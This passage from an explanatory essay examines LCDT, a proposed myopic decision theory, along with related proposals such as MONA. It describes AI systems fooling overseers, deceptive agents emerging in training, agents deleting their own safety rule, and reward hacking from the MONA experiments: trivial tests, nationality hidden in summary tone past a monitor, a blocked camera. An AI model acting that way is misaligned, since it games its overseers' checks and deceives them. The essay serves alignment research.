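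The remaining suggestion was to use finite factored sets, which might make it easier to infer such features from data. The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces them with a game of chess, in which each player's move depends on a guess about the other's reply. The aim is to model such dependencies without building in a notion of belief or agency. This avoids labelling variables as agents in advance, but someone would still need a criterion for which ones are agents.

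### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues offer such a criterion. An agent, in their definition, is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The test has two steps:

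1. Change how actions lead to outcomes, for example by usually putting the cheese on the left, and give the mouse a chance to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left.
2. Make the mouse's choice have no effect at all, and move the cheese again. If the mouse's behaviour no longer responds, it was responding because of what its choice could achieve.

A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Humans reliably pass, partly because someone can tell them what has changed, so the test would give LCDT the labels it needs most.

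A thermostat fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room, although a thermostat together with its designers would pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces. If LCDT used this test, an automated overseer with a fixed policy might not be labeled an agent, and the LCDT agent would then have a reason to fool it. The LCDT agent's own later decisions might also lose their agent labels once training ended. A language model could do better on the test, since people can describe a change to it in words.

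The test can also miss agents or identify agents where there are none. It detects a decision only if the experiment changes something the agent cares about and the agent can respond. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under stronger assumptions, including that every agent always maximizes its expected utility, which people often don't do. Nobody can run these experiments on every person an AI might meet, though researchers could run some of them in simulations.

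The test also takes the list of variables as given, so it doesn't settle how finely to divide the world. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) address this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by asking when a simpler model that treats a group as one agent still predicts the group's behaviour. In one of their examples, a learning program has an "actor" that chooses actions a "critic" rates highly, while the critic tries to predict the reward. Neither part aims to maximize the reward, but the whole program behaves as if it did. An LCDT agent that labelled only individual agents could therefore overlook a group with aims of its own, but it would still have no motive to influence the group through any labelled member.

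They also exclude trivial cases by requiring an agent to behave differently in at least two settings, since any variable maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Other work measures how goal-directed something is by how well a goal predicts its behaviour, on a scale from completely random choices to uniquely optimal ones. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the conceptual ambiguities behind this measure are not easily resolved. LCDT either cuts a link or keeps it, so someone using this measure would have to choose a threshold, and people who behave erratically might fall below it.

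Even a good test for agents might not keep the labels in place during training. The later summary of LCDT suggested cutting links to anything that counts as an agent at any level of detail, but warned that training might favour models without agents in them. In the earlier spare-part example, an LCDT agent that labels the seller as an agent offers 2 and gets nothing. If its model represents the seller as a mechanism, it offers 5 and gains 4 on average. Training that rewards results would favour the second model, even if the agent never planned to remove the label. Developers could test the real seller and find that an agent is missing from the model, but they would still have to work out which parts of the model represent the seller.

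## Whether training could produce such an agent and whether it would keep the rule

LCDT's formula computes a choice from a causal graph, a set of agent labels and a utility function, all of which must come from somewhere else. For the proposed imitator, the hardest input to supply is a model of HCH, a process nobody has observed.

### Where the model of HCH comes from

The later summary of LCDT, written under Hubinger's guidance, separates the decision rule from everything that supplies its causal graph. Shimi and Hubinger argued that the rule is myopic, but their argument doesn't cover how the agent learns the graph. Most of the agent's ability would come from this learning, and most of the danger could come from it as well.

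The summary's author saw a problem with each possible source of the model:

- Someone could give the agent a finished model of HCH. The rule then only copies out the model's answer, and safety depends on whatever built the model.
- The agent could decide to learn the model itself. But learning pays off by improving later decisions, which the agent plans as if it cannot influence.
- An outside process could build the model, such as gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. The agent then has no more say in the matter than a two-year-old has in the wiring of its brain. But LCDT doesn't restrict the outside process, so what it builds may not be myopic.

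To illustrate the second case with invented numbers, suppose an agent will have to predict a person's next 100 answers and can first study the person's old answers. Studying lowers its score by 1 and raises the number of correct predictions from 60 to 90. A CDT agent studies and scores 89. An LCDT agent with a prior of 0.5 on studying expects 75 correct predictions either way. It values studying at 74 and not studying at 75, so it doesn't study.

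Shimi noted in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that one could get around this by scoring the model itself on some measure that doesn't depend on influencing an agent. If a program immediately tested the improved model on some held-back answers and awarded 5 points, studying would score 79, so the agent would study.

Hubinger relied on the third source, since he said learning happens independently of the choice. But training that rewards results doesn't always favour accuracy. The summary's author worried that a wrong graph and a wrong rule might cancel each other out and produce an effective, deceptive agent.

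This could happen in the first door example. With an accurate graph, the LCDT robot forces the door and actually averages 4.4. Suppose training adds a false direct link from the robot's request to the door, so that the model predicts the door will open with probability 0.9 after a request, whatever the person does. The person is still labeled an agent, but LCDT doesn't cut the false link because it bypasses the person. The robot now asks and averages 8, so training reinforces the mistake. The robot would also lie if the model contained a similar link from lying to the door.

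The author suggested checking the graph for accuracy. But this graph predicts the door correctly in every ordinary case, so the check would have to include an unusual one, such as having the robot ask when nobody is there.

### Agents inside the simulation

Even if the agent starts with a good model, Collman objects that it will misjudge any adjustment to its simulation that works through the simulated people.

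Suppose the agent has time for one improvement. It can let the simulated people think for longer, which raises their chance of reaching HCH's answer from 0.6 to 0.9, or it can fix a small program that processes their answer, which adds 0.05 to the chance of a match. Longer thinking gives a 0.9 chance of matching HCH, and the fix gives 0.65. With a prior of 0.5 on each option, an LCDT agent expects the people to succeed with probability 0.75 whichever it chooses, so it scores longer thinking at 0.75 and the fix at 0.8, and chooses the fix.

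The same indifference kept the agent from making its simulated people always answer b in the argmax HCH problem with self-modification. An LCDT agent treats both changes alike because each works by influencing simulated people.

Hubinger conceded that this was a real concern but replied that it arises only if the agent runs other agents internally, and that having the goal of imitating an agent is not a problem in itself. He thought part of the difficulty was that the agent has to know which of its own computations to label as agents.

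Collman doubted that the imitator could avoid running agents. The imitator might need only some of HCH's responses, and a system that reproduces only part of an agent's behaviour might not count as an agent. The imitator might also build the simulation from parts that are not individually agents. But a real person can also be divided into such parts, and LCDT must not let the agent treat people as collections of non-agents.

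Collman also pointed out that an LCDT agent could create agents unintentionally. An adjustment that makes a program more useful might sometimes turn it into an agent. If the LCDT agent is completely indifferent to its influence on agents, it can't take care to avoid creating them.

Collman tentatively suggested numbering LCDT agents and letting each one keep its links to those with higher numbers. Agent 0 could then plan to direct agent 1, which would still plan as if it couldn't influence people. This differs from LCDT[N], which also restores influence on people. Collman expected that the numbering scheme probably wouldn't work. It wouldn't help in the example above, because the simulated people don't follow LCDT.

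### Whether the agent would keep the rule

Byrnes doubted that an agent could reason well enough to build a causal model without noticing that the edited model has links missing. Hubinger replied that the agent does know about the links, and that showing it would abandon LCDT requires finding a situation in which LCDT itself recommends the change. He thought there were none, because an LCDT agent never expects self-modification to achieve anything.

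Another commenter expected the rule to fail once an agent became intelligent enough. Such an agent might accept that it can't influence its future self, but still notice that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor would get it what it wants. The reply was that this is a labelling problem, since the model has to recognize that the processor is part of an agent.

Even with perfect labels, Hubinger's answer shows only that the agent has no reason to change its rule for the sake of its later decisions, not that it has a reason to keep the rule. Suppose the code that makes the cut takes up disk space worth 0.01 to the agent. In the edited model, the agent's later decisions are the same with or without this code, so deleting it scores 0.01 higher than keeping it. An LCDT agent would therefore delete the code and become a CDT agent.

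An agent is less likely to switch from CDT to LCDT than from LCDT to CDT. In the five-round imitation problem, a CDT agent expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps CDT and 9 if it switches to LCDT, so it would refuse to switch unless it received more than 1 in compensation. An agent that can rewrite itself may therefore lose LCDT over something trivial and then have good reason not to restore it.

Hubinger's claim is safer for an HCH imitator, which places no value on disk space.

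Outside training can also remove the rule. An LCDT agent has no motive to resist correction, which helps developers fix faults, but it also won't resist changes that damage the rule. Training that rewards long-run results would tend to damage it, because an LCDT agent can earn less than a CDT agent. In the spare-part example, the CDT agent earns 4 on average and the LCDT agent earns nothing.

Hubinger's November 2021 plan is meant to prevent this by induction. Early in training, before the model is capable of deception, developers would use tools for inspecting its internal structure to guide it into a class of safe models. They would then use a training procedure in which no step can take the model out of that class. If both parts work, the model remains safe however long training lasts.

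One way to do the second part would be to let the model supervise its own training with the inspection tools. Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter, asked how this could work when the tools are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive. The successor might already be deceptive by the time the model inspects it. An LCDT agent would also make a poor supervisor unless it was imitating a good one, because it plans as if it can't affect its successor's decisions.

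Shimi and Hubinger mentioned two other approaches. Overseers could check whether a model's decisions fit LCDT, although this test would reject models that are myopic in some other way. Developers could implement LCDT directly on top of a learned model of the world. They would then know which rule the agent started with, but they would still need an accurate graph with the right labels.

### How likely training is to find such an agent

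Hubinger did not expect the eventual solution to look much like LCDT. He thought that specifying the concept of an agent would take too many "bits of complexity". His best guess was that neural network training tends to produce simple models, subject to a limit on how long they take to run. In the simplest version of this idea, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its probability. A model that needs 20 more bits than an equally successful one would be about a million times less likely.

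Hubinger preferred a goal defined only on the agent's own actions. This requires a robust Cartesian boundary, meaning that the agent's idea of what counts as its action does not change as it learns more facts. He thought such a boundary would be fairly easy to specify for an agent with a good model of the world. He considered LCDT useful as an upper limit on the difficulty of specifying myopia, because it shows that this need not be harder than specifying agency.

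Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals. The system has to do long-term planning to imitate HCH anyway, so Ngo thought it would much more naturally acquire those goals than the goal of imitation. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal, which was why his plan included the inspection tools and the induction. Myopia only had to be simple enough for those steps to work.

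Ngo still saw no reason to think myopia more natural than "obey humans". Hubinger replied that people already know how to build weak myopic optimizers, but can't build an optimizer that obeys humans at any level of ability. Ngo asked what Hubinger was referring to, and nobody in the thread answered. Being able to write a weak myopic program by hand is little evidence about what training will produce in a large network.

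TekhneMakre expected far-reaching reasoning to lead to far-reaching goals by default, and said that a system with such goals would almost certainly deceive. Hubinger replied that this would not happen with a model that only tries to imitate a person who would never deceive.

TekhneMakre then listed what such a model would require:

- It is really trying only to imitate.
- It doesn't accidentally pursue something else along the way.
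- Training doesn't tip it into pursuing harmful goals of its own.

Hubinger thought LCDT met the first two conditions and called the third the hardest part of the plan. TekhneMakre replied that even the first is "barely even logically consistent", because a system must organize its own thinking strategically to imitate well, and that means trying to do something besides imitate.

The formula defines an agent whose only final goal is a match, so the first condition is consistent. But an LCDT agent may be able to reason at length only if the whole process counts as one decision. LCDT doesn't restrict strategic thinking inside a decision, and TekhneMakre expected the trouble to start there.

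### Predictors that ignore their own influence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers using a language model purely as a predictor, for example by asking what researchers in a described situation would write. One danger is that a prediction can make itself come true. Traders who see a forecast that a share price will fall may sell and cause the fall. Even a model that optimizes only the accuracy of its current forecast therefore has an incentive to choose forecasts that people will make true.

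The solution would be a predictor that is blind to these consequences, and the paper mentions LCDT as one way to make a predictor partly blind to them. But it adds that controlling which decision theory a model learns "seems extremely difficult", and that decision theory may be the wrong way to describe a predictor.

Training such an agent is difficult, on the paper's account, because historical text contains no examples where the model's own predictions affected the outcome, or where they should have but didn't. A predictor that allows for its influence and one that ignores it would therefore do equally well on the training data.

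LCDT would not remove the influence either. Suppose a share price falls with probability 0.9 if the model forecasts a fall and 0.4 if it forecasts a rise, and the model gets 1 for a correct forecast. A CDT model forecasts a fall because its expected score is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for a rise. With a prior of 0.5 on making each forecast, an LCDT model expects a fall with probability 0.65, so it also forecasts a fall. Traders respond in the same way to both models, although only the CDT model took into account how its forecast would affect them. The forecast that traders act on also depends on the LCDT model's prior. With a prior of 0.1 on forecasting a fall, the model would expect a fall with probability 0.45 and forecast a rise.

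Redwood Research returned to the idea in April 2026 as a possible way to keep its chain of forecasts from becoming self-fulfilling. In its example, several AI laboratories consult a forecast of whether their competitors will remain cautious. The forecast predicts a race, so each laboratory speeds up. Redwood mentions LCDT models among the possible remedies, but notes that the remedies have their own problems and would need at least some modification.

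### MONA

Other researchers have tested a different form of myopia on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest total of present and expected future rewards. MONA trains it on the present step alone, using

r_MONA = r_I + r_A.

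Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive over the present state and rewards, but not over later ones. An ordinarily trained agent has this incentive over both present and later states and rewards.

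MONA ignores the future rewards that follow from an action, whether or not an agent is involved, while LCDT ignores only effects that pass through agents. A MONA agent learns from a person's approval and has a reason to manipulate that person into approving the present step. An LCDT agent has no reason to manipulate the person or to earn approval.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback:

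- **Writing code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well while its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower but its code was better.
- **Deciding on loans.** The same kind of model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor hardly ever noticed. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.
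- **Pushing boxes.** A simple agent in a grid world was meant to push one box into a hole, but could get extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. It did this when training looked far enough ahead, but not under MONA.

LCDT would do better on some of the three tasks than on others. Suppose an LCDT agent values the total reward and models its own later decisions as agents but the scoring programs as machinery. In the loan task, hiding the nationality helps only through the agent's later decision, so the agent has no reason to hide it.

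In the coding task, however, the tests affect the final score directly as well as through the later code. Suppose any code the agent could write passes the trivial tests but passes good tests only 60% of the time. The agent then writes trivial tests whatever its prior, for the same reason as in the half-built factory example. In the grid world, blocking the camera also changes later rewards directly, so the agent's choice depends on how the prior fills in its later moves.

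MONA can fail if the approval depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The agent learned to signal the nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as hardcoding the expected test answers.

The guarantee covers only the incentives this training creates. A model could still pursue a multi-step plan because of a tendency it acquired elsewhere. The learners that cooperated in Krueger and colleagues' experiments are another reason for caution.

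MONA also prevents agents from learning good strategies that their overseers fail to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a mistake to expert players at first but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for present systems. In the 2021 thread, Quintin Pope doubted that the field would adopt a myopic method if it gave noticeably worse results. Hubinger replied that, for practical uses, alignment is part of what counts as a good result.

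Nobody appears to have built or tested a full LCDT agent. The closest experiment is the bluffing game by Sahbane and colleagues, but their player didn't have to find the agents in a learned model or plan around its own later decisions.
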